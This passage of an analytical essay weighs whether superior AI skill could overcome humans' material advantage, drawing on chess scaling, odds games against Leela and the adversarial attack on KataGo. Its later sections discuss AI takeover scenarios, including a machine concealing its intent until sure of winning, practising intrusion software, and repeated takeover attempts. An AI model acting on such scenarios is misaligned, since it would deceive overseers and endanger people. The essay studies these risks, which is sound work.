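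According to Stockfish's guide, when the engine scores a position as exactly even, a game between equally strong opponents is almost certain to end in a draw. In a 2016 forum discussion, *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from Komodo's results to estimate that doubling its time would stop helping at a rating of around 3,700 to 3,800, because by then it would draw every game against itself.

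Engine developers get round the problem by starting games from lopsided openings. Each engine plays the better side once and the worse side once, so a stronger engine can win from the good side and draw from the bad one. With these openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by about 165 points in both ten-second and one-minute games. With balanced openings, its lead fell from 108 points in the faster games to 72 in the slower ones, even though the gap in skill, measured by how many times as much time Stockfish 14 needed to catch up, had grown.

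A thousand times more computing power may barely help a chess engine that starts level with a near-perfect opponent, but it may still help a lot against an opponent who makes mistakes, as people often do in chess and elsewhere. Grace's question about headroom applies here too. Business and war may or may not have a similar ceiling, and nobody has a way to measure how close today's companies and armies are to the best possible performance.

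### Training and searching in Hex

A program can spend computing power on learning a game beforehand or on thinking about each move during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having them play themselves on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

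In Hex, at skill levels between random and perfect play, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, twice the figure for chess. A program with double its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones points out that a simple contest has the same result. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If you draw 200 and your opponent draws 100, you will have the highest number two times in three. Perhaps training gives a Hex program a stock of strategies in proportion to the computation, and the program with the best strategy wins, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

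The gains stopped once play was perfect, which took less than three hours of training on one graphics card for the 9×9 board. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so on larger boards skill could keep improving with far more computing power.

Jones also found that ten times the training computation could replace about fifteen times the search during play. With ten times the training, a program that had examined 150 positions per move could play as well by examining ten. He had expected that gaining strength through search would take less computation than gaining it through training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet.

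The trade-off between training and search matters most to someone running many copies of a program. Training happens once, but every copy searches on every move, so heavy training greatly reduces the computation needed to run a huge workforce of machines. But the developer has to use the training computation well. If the pattern in two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago, holds for Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to a hundred times too small. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimates that larger networks would have played better after the same training time.

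### Language models

No single game measures the skill of language models, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines their results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that ten times the training computation adds about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. As in chess, multiplying computing power by a given factor has added roughly the same number of points over a very wide range.

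Developers also learn to get more from the same computation. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress* and measure it by how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues put the reduction for a model at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 700-fold over seven years, which is about 2.5-fold a year. They collect other estimates:

- 3-fold a year for the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text;
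- 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, depending on the study;
- 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, in a study that measured both.

Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth from computation and algorithms if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and about 40% if it is tenfold. The two contributions are hard to separate because some algorithmic improvements only help in very large training runs. A developer who stopped adding computation would therefore also lose some of the benefit of better algorithms.

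Training computation and skill can be only loosely connected. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. OpenAI had put its effort into *post-training*, in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks and gets feedback. Each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

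Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI used less computing power overall to get a better model. It leaves out the experiments through which OpenAI learned to train a good model with less computing power. Epoch thinks that with experiments included, the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs.

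The size of a company's largest data centre is only a rough guide to how much computation went into its best model. The company may also use the same chips to run experiments or answer customers' questions, and it can spread one training run across several sites. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in a talk quoted in *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster of machines had enough computing power to train GPT-4.5. You also can't tell which company has the better model just from how much computation each one used. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

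### Machines that speed up their own development

All these figures describe gains people made by adding hardware and improving programs. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to make the improvements, and its speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

Progress seems to get harder in most fields. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in areas from farming to semiconductors has taken more and more researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in a field would speed up only if a 1% larger stock of ideas raised the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%, and the measured increase is well below that. AI differs because its products can do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster without more people or chips.

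Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. One unit of algorithmic progress means multiplying efficiency by *e*, or about 2.7, and it adds about 6.5 points, if better methods raise the score as much as extra hardware does. That leaves

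1 × extra research per index point × 6.5 > 1

so each point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would have had to get about 15% more research done by switching to it.

The best available estimate is that each point of model improvement raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, while in February 2025 the best evidence showed no clear benefit from AI. The models improved by 16 points in between, and sixteen gains of 9% multiply to about four. With 0.09 in the condition, the product is a little under 0.6. One unit of progress then leads to roughly 0.6 units more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half units. This is like Chalmers's example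 of machines that keep improving each other without ever getting very far.

The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain it rests on is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% a point. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and much of AI research is spent waiting for experiments, which faster programming doesn't shorten. But 9% is an average, and the benefit has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be more than 17% a point, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

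AI companies report figures that suggest rapid change, but nobody outside has checked most of them. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its programming tool. Code output per person had risen eightfold. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, but even if it did, and the whole rise came over those 16 points, the gain would be about 13% a point. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with its researchers' choices. The newest model's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

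OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's spending on AI programming rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending shows how useful OpenAI's researchers expect the tools to be, but not how many more discoveries they make.

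An acceleration could also start and then slow down. Suppose a training run splits its computation equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would cut the total computation by slightly less than half, and improving it further would save little more. Some parts of the work are also already close to their limits. If a piece of software uses 50% of what a chip can do, using the chip better can at most double the software's speed.

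Cunningham and colleagues think a runaway improvement is more likely in the near term for narrow skills than for broad ones. Software can check the results of tuning a training run, as it can in programming and mathematics. An AI could become very good at making its successors cheaper to train, and each successor could be better at this than the last, without any of them learning much about running a company or winning an election.

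## Chess handicap games: skill against a material disadvantage

When both sides start with equal material, the better chess player nearly always wins. In a struggle for control of the world, though, people would start with far more resources than a machine. Chess players have long made their games more interesting with a similar imbalance, called giving *odds*, in which the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing. Because ratings measure skill and missing pieces are easy to count, we can use odds games to measure how much material cancels out a lead in skill.

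### An amateur with an extra queen

In the 2023 experiment, titotal won nine in ten of the queen-odds games already mentioned, and also played the same engine, Stockfish 14, with smaller advantages. With two extra bishops, the contest was about even, although titotal describes only four games, two lost and two won. With an extra rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row, drew one, and then needed some thirty more to get a win, a success rate of around 2%. With an extra knight, titotal won no games.

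Titotal won with a simple method, which was to avoid wild tactics, check for obvious traps, and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Even exchanges increase the relative advantage of the side with more material. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal started a queen-odds game with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. If each side then loses both knights and both bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the advantage grows to 50%. Exchanges also make the game safer because they leave the engine fewer pieces to set traps with.

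The extra rook was much harder to use. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so for the first part of each game Stockfish was playing with roughly equal forces. By the time titotal's rook became active, most of the lead had gone. In one game, titotal was still ahead by the equivalent of three pawns and spotted a trap in which a knight would attack king and rook together. Only one rook move would have kept the advantage, but titotal chose a different one to escape the knight and fell into a second trap involving a bishop.

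These effects are very large in rating terms. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 2% against an opponent rated 3549 is rated about 2870 (titotal gives 2750). An extra rook therefore let an amateur score about as well against Stockfish as Magnus Carlsen would from a level start. With the extra queen, the amateur's equivalent rating is about 3900, well above Stockfish's.

Titotal uses these results to answer Robert Miles's chess analogy. If a large enough lead in skill were always decisive, Stockfish would have won without its queen.

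However, extra material only helps a player who knows how to use it. When titotal was a child, titotal's father could start without a queen and still win. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably soon lose a piece by accident anyway.

### What a missing piece costs

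Ted Sanders, who writes that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence," reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. He puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and takes from Kaufman an estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. He reckons that without its queen, AlphaZero would play like someone rated about 1500. (This values the queen at ten pawns; the usual nine would give 1700.) A grandmaster rated 2500 would then have a 1,000-point lead and an expected score of 99.7%, and so should win easily.

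His figure was about right for the engines of the time. Leela's developers added a queen-odds version to the chess site Lichess before anyone had trained a network specially for it. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts that version's strength at around 1800 on the site's scale for games at moderate speed. Titotal, an 1100 player by international standards, is rated 1600 on that scale.

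The weak point in the calculation is that it assumes a pawn is always worth 200 points. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a preprint from April 2022, Hintze tested how this value varies by having Stockfish 11 play itself. He combined twenty search depths with twenty-one starting armies, ranging from a full set to one without its queen, a bishop and a knight, to make 420 players. Each played every other nine times with each colour, for roughly 1.6 million games in all, and Hintze calculated a rating for each player.

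Engines with a shallow search generally lost more rating points from the same missing piece than engines with a deep one, partly because deep searchers draw more games. This is the opposite of Kaufman's rule, under which a handicap is worth more points among better players. Both may be right, because they concern different players. Hintze's weakest engine was still rated about 1600, and even an engine with a shallow search makes steady use of an extra knight, which a child does not.

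I wouldn't rely on the preprint for exact figures on how much skill offsets a given material disadvantage. Hintze's first calculation produced ratings from about −2500 to 5000, and Hintze needed several fitted curves to convert them into something like human ratings. Hintze calls the results a well-informed hypothesis. The results also come from Stockfish playing against itself, and people make different mistakes.

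Hintze was puzzled that losing a bishop and a pawn hurt an engine more than losing a rook, since the usual piece values make the rook worth more. Kaufman's values in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* seem to explain this. He argues that in the starting position a knight is worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8, if the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1. A bishop and a pawn are then worth 4.5, more than a rook. Two bishops are worth 7, nearly as much as a queen, which fits titotal's experience that two extra bishops were far more useful than an extra rook.

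### Best play and play aimed at mistakes

Stockfish chooses the move that turns out best if the opponent replies as well as possible. This rule works very well in a level game but poorly in one that is already lost. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against good enough replies, so the rule does little to favor moves that set the opponent difficult problems over moves that lose slowly without setting any.

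Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between best play and play that exploits an opponent's mistakes. The safest strategy is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. Nobody can expect to beat it, but it gains nothing against a bad player. If your opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, you can always play paper and expect to win half the games, draw a quarter and lose a quarter. You do better than you would with the safe strategy, as long as your opponent doesn't notice and switch to scissors.

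Leela's developers moved their odds-playing programs towards the second kind of play. They began with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Then they retrained the neural network that suggests moves and judges positions. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training it on games in which Leela, a knight down, faced an engine that imitated strong human players. Later networks each learned from 100,000 to 500,000 such games. According to one of the developers, quoted in Kaufman's thread, Leela was always the side missing a piece, so the network learned to play that side like a machine and predict human-like moves from its opponent.

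The largest change to the search itself came in February 2025. Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves, one position at a time. It spends most of its effort on the moves that look best for each side, so the longer it searches, the better the replies it expects from its opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes this for the opponent's moves only. After a set number of looks at a position where the opponent is to move, the program stops updating its prediction of what the opponent will do. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in the proportions it had reached by then, but keeps improving its own moves.

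Suppose Leela's search examines the opponent's replies to a trap 40 times, looking 36 times at natural moves that fall into it and 4 times at the one move that refutes it. Leela's expected score is 60% if the trap works and zero if it doesn't. It could also play a quiet move with an expected score of 20% whatever the reply.

- An ordinary search keeps looking, finds that the refutation is the opponent's best reply, and spends nearly all its later effort there. The value of the trap falls towards zero, and Leela plays the quiet move.
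- With search-contempt, the refutation keeps its one-tenth share. The trap is worth 0.9 × 60%, or 54%, and Leela sets it.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

At queen odds, the ordinary search played worse with 25 times as much computation. Beyond about 800 positions, it found the refutations of its own tricks and stopped trying them. In the level games of the previous section, extra computation helped less and less, but it still helped. It stopped doing harm at queen odds when Joshi changed what the program was searching for. This change, called search-contempt, added about 150 rating points against people online.

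Play of this kind has a drawback, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thinks the queen-odds bot sometimes throws a piece away in one move because it assumes its opponent will examine only 40 positions, which is about the level of a player for whom queen odds make an even game. If the opponent sees further than that, the trick loses. The developers have since made the bot spend part of its effort on an ordinary search to catch most of these blunders.

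Knowledge of human psychology does not explain the whole improvement. Players often complain that the bots refuse to exchange pieces, and assume this is meant to confuse people. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, replies that refusing is correct against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. For the same reason, titotal's strategy is to trade pieces when ahead. Kaufman also reports that the bots do about as well against a program that imitates a 2500 player as against a 2500 human. The bots are exploiting the mistakes of weaker players, and programs make some of those mistakes too.

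### Knights and rooks

The first strong results came at knight odds. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. In 2024 the retrained Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in an unofficial match. Each player had fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14 to 2 to Leela at knight odds in blitz (games of a few minutes). He then played a match at rook odds, with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, and lost 9½ to 4½, though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games.

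The tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a better test than blitz, where people can blunder under time pressure. Leela Chess Zero describes 31 games at rook odds in which each human had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, with cash prizes for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, in as many as twelve games at once, on one graphics card in a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166.

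To turn that into a rating, first work out the score:

(18 + 8 × ½) / 31 = 22/31, or about 71%

Leela's opponents scored the other 9 points. The Elo formula, run backwards, gives the rating lead that goes with a ratio of 22 to 9:

400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Adding this to the opponents' average gives 2166 + 155 = 2321, above the 2300 a player needs for FIDE Master, the third-highest title in international chess.

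A rating based on 31 games could easily be out by 100 points in either direction. Twelve of the seventeen players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength, which would make the true figure higher. Leela also did better against stronger opponents. In 17 games against players rated 2150 or more, it performed at 2417, about the level of an international master, the title just below grandmaster. The developers explain that the bot assumes its opponent is good enough to score half the points, so if the opening goes badly it allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players took but stronger players declined.

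Like titotal, the humans who won simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive. Most of the losers didn't make an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated until they missed something deep or ran short of time, then used their further small errors to win what had become a close game.

### Queens

In March 2026 the Leela team offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot that started without its queen, while the human started without a knight. To win the prize, the player had to come out ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games within sixteen hours (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). At three minutes a game, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move.

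Even then, several grandmasters and nine international masters failed. The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700. He won 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. The next-best player at that time limit, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Players could draw fairly easily, but they often failed to win endgames when only a piece ahead, and their wins took more than seventy moves on average. Humans can study the machine's habits too. Xiong said it had helped him to practise beforehand with one-minute games against the bot that plays without a queen.

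Full queen odds are harder for the machine. The available results depend heavily on the time limit:

| Time for each player | Results at queen odds |
|---|---|
| One minute | Nakamura drew a five-game match; by April 2025, the best score by anyone with at least ten games as Black was just under 35% |
| Three minutes | Leela beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 3–1 in July 2025 |
| Three minutes plus two seconds a move | In March and April 2025, a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even against Leela playing White, or 2607 against Leela playing Black |
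| Slow blitz and longer | Kaufman, then aged 78, reported in December 2025 that he generally won |

The Ehlvest result comes from a post by Kaufman that Restrepo (2025) quotes in the same thread. Ehlvest was once fifth in the world and, at 63, had a rating of 2532, almost exactly that of the grandmaster in Sanders's calculation. He was expected to win easily but lost. However, he played faster than he needed to, which he thought was the main reason he lost, and four games is a very small sample. Sanders's prediction may well still be correct at slow time limits. A new network introduced in December 2025 added about fifty points to the bot's strength in tests against other programs. This helps it in blitz, but the gain is small compared with the effect of the clock.

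### Time to think

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) that blitz proves nothing because silly mistakes are too easy to make. He asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. But he accepted that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

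In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, with an average rating of 2714, Leela had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, also at rook odds but with more time for the humans, its performance rating was 2321. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference of nearly 600 points is roughly how much the extra time helped the humans. The Leela team had expected a difference of about 500 based on ordinary chess, and they think the gap is wider in odds games.

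Nobody knows exactly how much time it would take to reverse each blitz result. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggests that Nakamura would be about level at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. The extra time would have to make up the 338 rating points that correspond to a 14 to 2 loss, and another forum member doubted it could. Kaufman has sometimes overestimated the human's chances. He had also thought rook odds would be suitable for Nakamura in blitz, and Nakamura lost that match by 5 points.

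A person who is a queen ahead of a machine usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. People make such blunders much more often with seconds left on the clock than with half an hour. The machine's position is still hopeless, and a careful player with enough time can win.

### From the board to the world

Titotal's main claim, that a material advantage can beat skill, has held up. No chess program can play well enough to make missing pieces irrelevant. Playing without a rook lowered an engine's rating in slow games from roughly 3500 to about 2300, a loss of more than 1,000 points.

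The handicap at which titotal started winning turned out to be too small to keep people safe from every chess program, though. In 2023, a machine without its queen lost to a casual player. By 2025, a few volunteers with home computers had developed one that didn't assume its opponent would find the best reply, and it took an opponent near international master strength to hold it level in blitz when it played without its queen. (The comparison is loose because the time limits and opponents were different.) Similarly, if today's AI systems fail at a task with few resources, that doesn't show that no system could succeed with them.

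The odds bots could practise and lose without consequence, which a machine planning a takeover might not be able to do. They learned from hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitated human players, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games against opponents on Lichess. There is no comparable supply of attempted takeovers to learn from, though a machine could practise some parts of a takeover, such as writing software that breaks into computers.

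How much time pressure matters depends on how long the conflict lasts. In a conflict lasting minutes, people would have to decide as quickly as blitz players, and one of titotal's readers thinks a machine could be so much faster than us that we would be like plants to it. A conflict lasting months would give people time to check their moves and get help from other machines. A player with an extra queen and the help of an engine, as in the advanced chess described earlier, would hardly need to be good at chess. Titotal similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't.

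Chess also leaves out many of the things a clever but outnumbered side would normally use. Titotal lists secrets, betrayal and new technology among them, and concedes that they all favour the more intelligent side. Human generals have won battles against armies far more than 30% larger than theirs. Another reader of titotal's points out that good human players reliably beat computer opponents in strategy video games, even though the computers often get extra resources to make up for playing badly.

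On the other hand, people's material advantage over a newly built machine might be worth much more than a queen. As titotal remarks, it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers. Nobody knows how many pawns an army or a power station is worth. The odds games show that some amount of material outweighs a given lead in skill, but not whether people have that much.

Humans would also have to win more reliably in the world than in a chess match, where Titotal's nine wins out of ten would be a good result. If ten machines each made one attempt to take over, and each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a failed one would warn people and might lead them to take away the resources that the next machine needed.

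Titotal's argument assumes that people catch the machine early, while their advantage is greatest. Several readers doubt this. One argues that detecting deceit depends on intelligence, so a superintelligent machine would stay hidden until it was sure of winning. In chess, both players know when the game has started. If people didn't know they were in a conflict, their armies would be like titotal's extra rook, a material advantage stuck in the corner while the other side moved. But hiding also takes skill, and a machine that isn't yet good enough at it may be caught trying. The objection is therefore strongest if the machine becomes extremely capable before it does anything suspicious.

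## How far superiority in one task carries over to others

The odds games measure only skill at chess. Taking control of the world would require many other skills, so a chess engine's strength should worry people only if skill at one task tends to bring skill at others. Psychologists call this *transfer*, and they have been testing chess masters' other abilities since the 1920s.

### Chess players away from the board

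The best-known experiment, in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), tested memory. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner were shown positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. They looked at each position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The master put about sixteen pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random instead, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

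So the master didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon think that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but for a master one item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. That is enough to remember twenty or more pieces, as long as they stand in groups that come up in games.

The sample was only three people, and the result didn't hold exactly. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected thirteen similar experiments. In twelve of them, the strongest players remembered more of the random positions than the weakest did. The difference was small, though. Players rated 400 Elo points higher remembered about five more pieces from a real position but only one more from a random one. The likely reason is that masters know so many patterns that a few appear in a random position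 by chance. Some of the skill carries over, but most of it disappears when the new task no longer resembles chess.

Strong chess players tend to score somewhat higher than weak ones on cognitive tests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and test scores. (A correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.) A player one standard deviation above average at chess would therefore be expected to score about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on the tests, or roughly 4 IQ points. For reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 among young players and only 0.11 among adults. Chess skill was also more closely connected with ability at numbers (0.35) than with the ability to picture shapes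 and space (0.13).

We can't tell from a correlation whether chess makes people cleverer or clever people take up chess. Finding out requires experiments that teach chess to some children and not to others. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed such experiments. The lessons seemed to raise the children's scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. A gain of 0.34 would move an average child ahead of about 63% of the class.

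Unfortunately, most of these experiments compared the chess players with children who got no special activity at all. Any new and exciting activity might have raised the scores for a while, and so might the expectation of doing better. Only one of the chess studies gave the other children something else to do, and there the gain was 0.10. I would not put much weight on one study, but the same thing happened in other fields:

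| Training | Gain over children with no special activity | Gain over children with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Practising one task that used working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved children's results on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation, but had little effect on less similar skills. A later review, *Cognitive Training*, puts the overall effect of training on skills unlike those practised at zero.

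Chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, but Sala and Gobet think this is because cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Chess skill is therefore weak evidence of general ability in a person and, as Chollet argued, no evidence of it in a chess engine.

These results are consistent with the existence of general ability. Burgoyne and colleagues note that scores on cognitive tests predict people's results at school and at work better than any other single measure. The children in the experiments already had general ability, and a course in one subject didn't add to it. A machine that learned thousands of subjects at once would be in a different position, so we can't infer from the chess lessons what would happen to it.

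### One method, three games

AlphaZero is the usual example of a game-playing machine that wasn't narrow. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Using the same learning method for each game, it played against itself and became stronger than the best existing programs at all three.

However, DeepMind trained a new neural network for each game, so nothing learned about chess helped with Go. Each network could play only its own game. The chess network took in an 8×8 board and gave a probability for every possible chess move. A Go board has 19×19 points and a Go move puts down a new stone, so the chess network could neither take in a Go position nor choose a Go move.

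So AlphaZero's method was much more general than any player it produced, which fits Sutton's argument about methods. A company with enough computing power could therefore make superhuman players for one game after another, none of which could do anything else. To outsiders, this might look like one machine getting better at everything.

Like Sutton's examples, though, all three games allow plenty of practice and have a clear result. AlphaZero's success is much less informative about tasks where practice is slow and people disagree about how to score performance.

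### Draws that Stockfish takes for wins

Even within chess, an engine isn't better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, gives the example of a blocked position in which White has extra rooks but no way to use them. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth indefinitely. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White.

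Players call a defence like this a *fortress*. Stockfish relies on searching ahead, and in a fortress there is always another harmless move to look at and White always has more pieces. It finds the draw only when its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A person notices that nothing can get through the wall, however many moves are played.

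The author also recalls a puzzle that they and a friend judged correctly and the engine at first did not, so this can happen in positions that nobody invented to embarrass a computer. A commenter explains why the developers haven't put it right. Every change to Stockfish has to prove itself in games against the previous version, fortresses are rare, and a program that recognised them has not gained enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses and was slightly weaker overall. (There has been some recent progress.)

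This is only one person's demonstration, but its reasoning and conclusion are sound. Stockfish still beats every human despite this weakness. To exploit it, a player would first have to reach a fortress without losing, and would then gain only a draw, because Stockfish doesn't lose a drawn position just because it evaluates it as winning.

The author expects the same of AI in general, so that a machine could be worse than people at some tasks and still beat them in a fight for control of the future. That is right if the machine's weaknesses are too minor to make it lose, but in Go somebody found a weakness serious enough to lose games.

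### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and you capture a group of your opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it.

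The attacking program learned by much the same method as AlphaZero, with two changes. It played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that its opponent would choose moves the same way it did. It couldn't look inside the network or make illegal moves.

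The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. This looks like a technicality, and once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

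So the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found something more serious. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually believes it has a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often realises the danger just one move before the ring disappears. Against the ordinary KataGo, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is already enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions a move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. (On a good home computer, that much search would take over an hour for each move.)

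The attacker isn't good at Go, and amateurs beat it. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo means a lead of about 620 points, which would make it easily the best Go player in the world. No set of ratings can be right for all these players, because KataGo beats the professionals, the professionals beat the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings work when a player who is better than another is also better than the players the other one beats. A program's rating predicts how it will do against its usual opponents, but gives very little information about how it will do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

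People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone, human or machine. In the chess odds games, the weaker player needed extra material to have a chance, but Pelrine could give it away and still win because he knew how to exploit a weakness in the program's play.

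Other players have since used the same trick against several other leading programs. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not played before, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine had understood the trick and could adapt it, and in this case the human's skill transferred better than the machine's.

### The repairs

People who play Go can learn to avoid the trap in a few minutes, but extra training did not reliably teach the superhuman KataGo to do so. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings, and the original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version.

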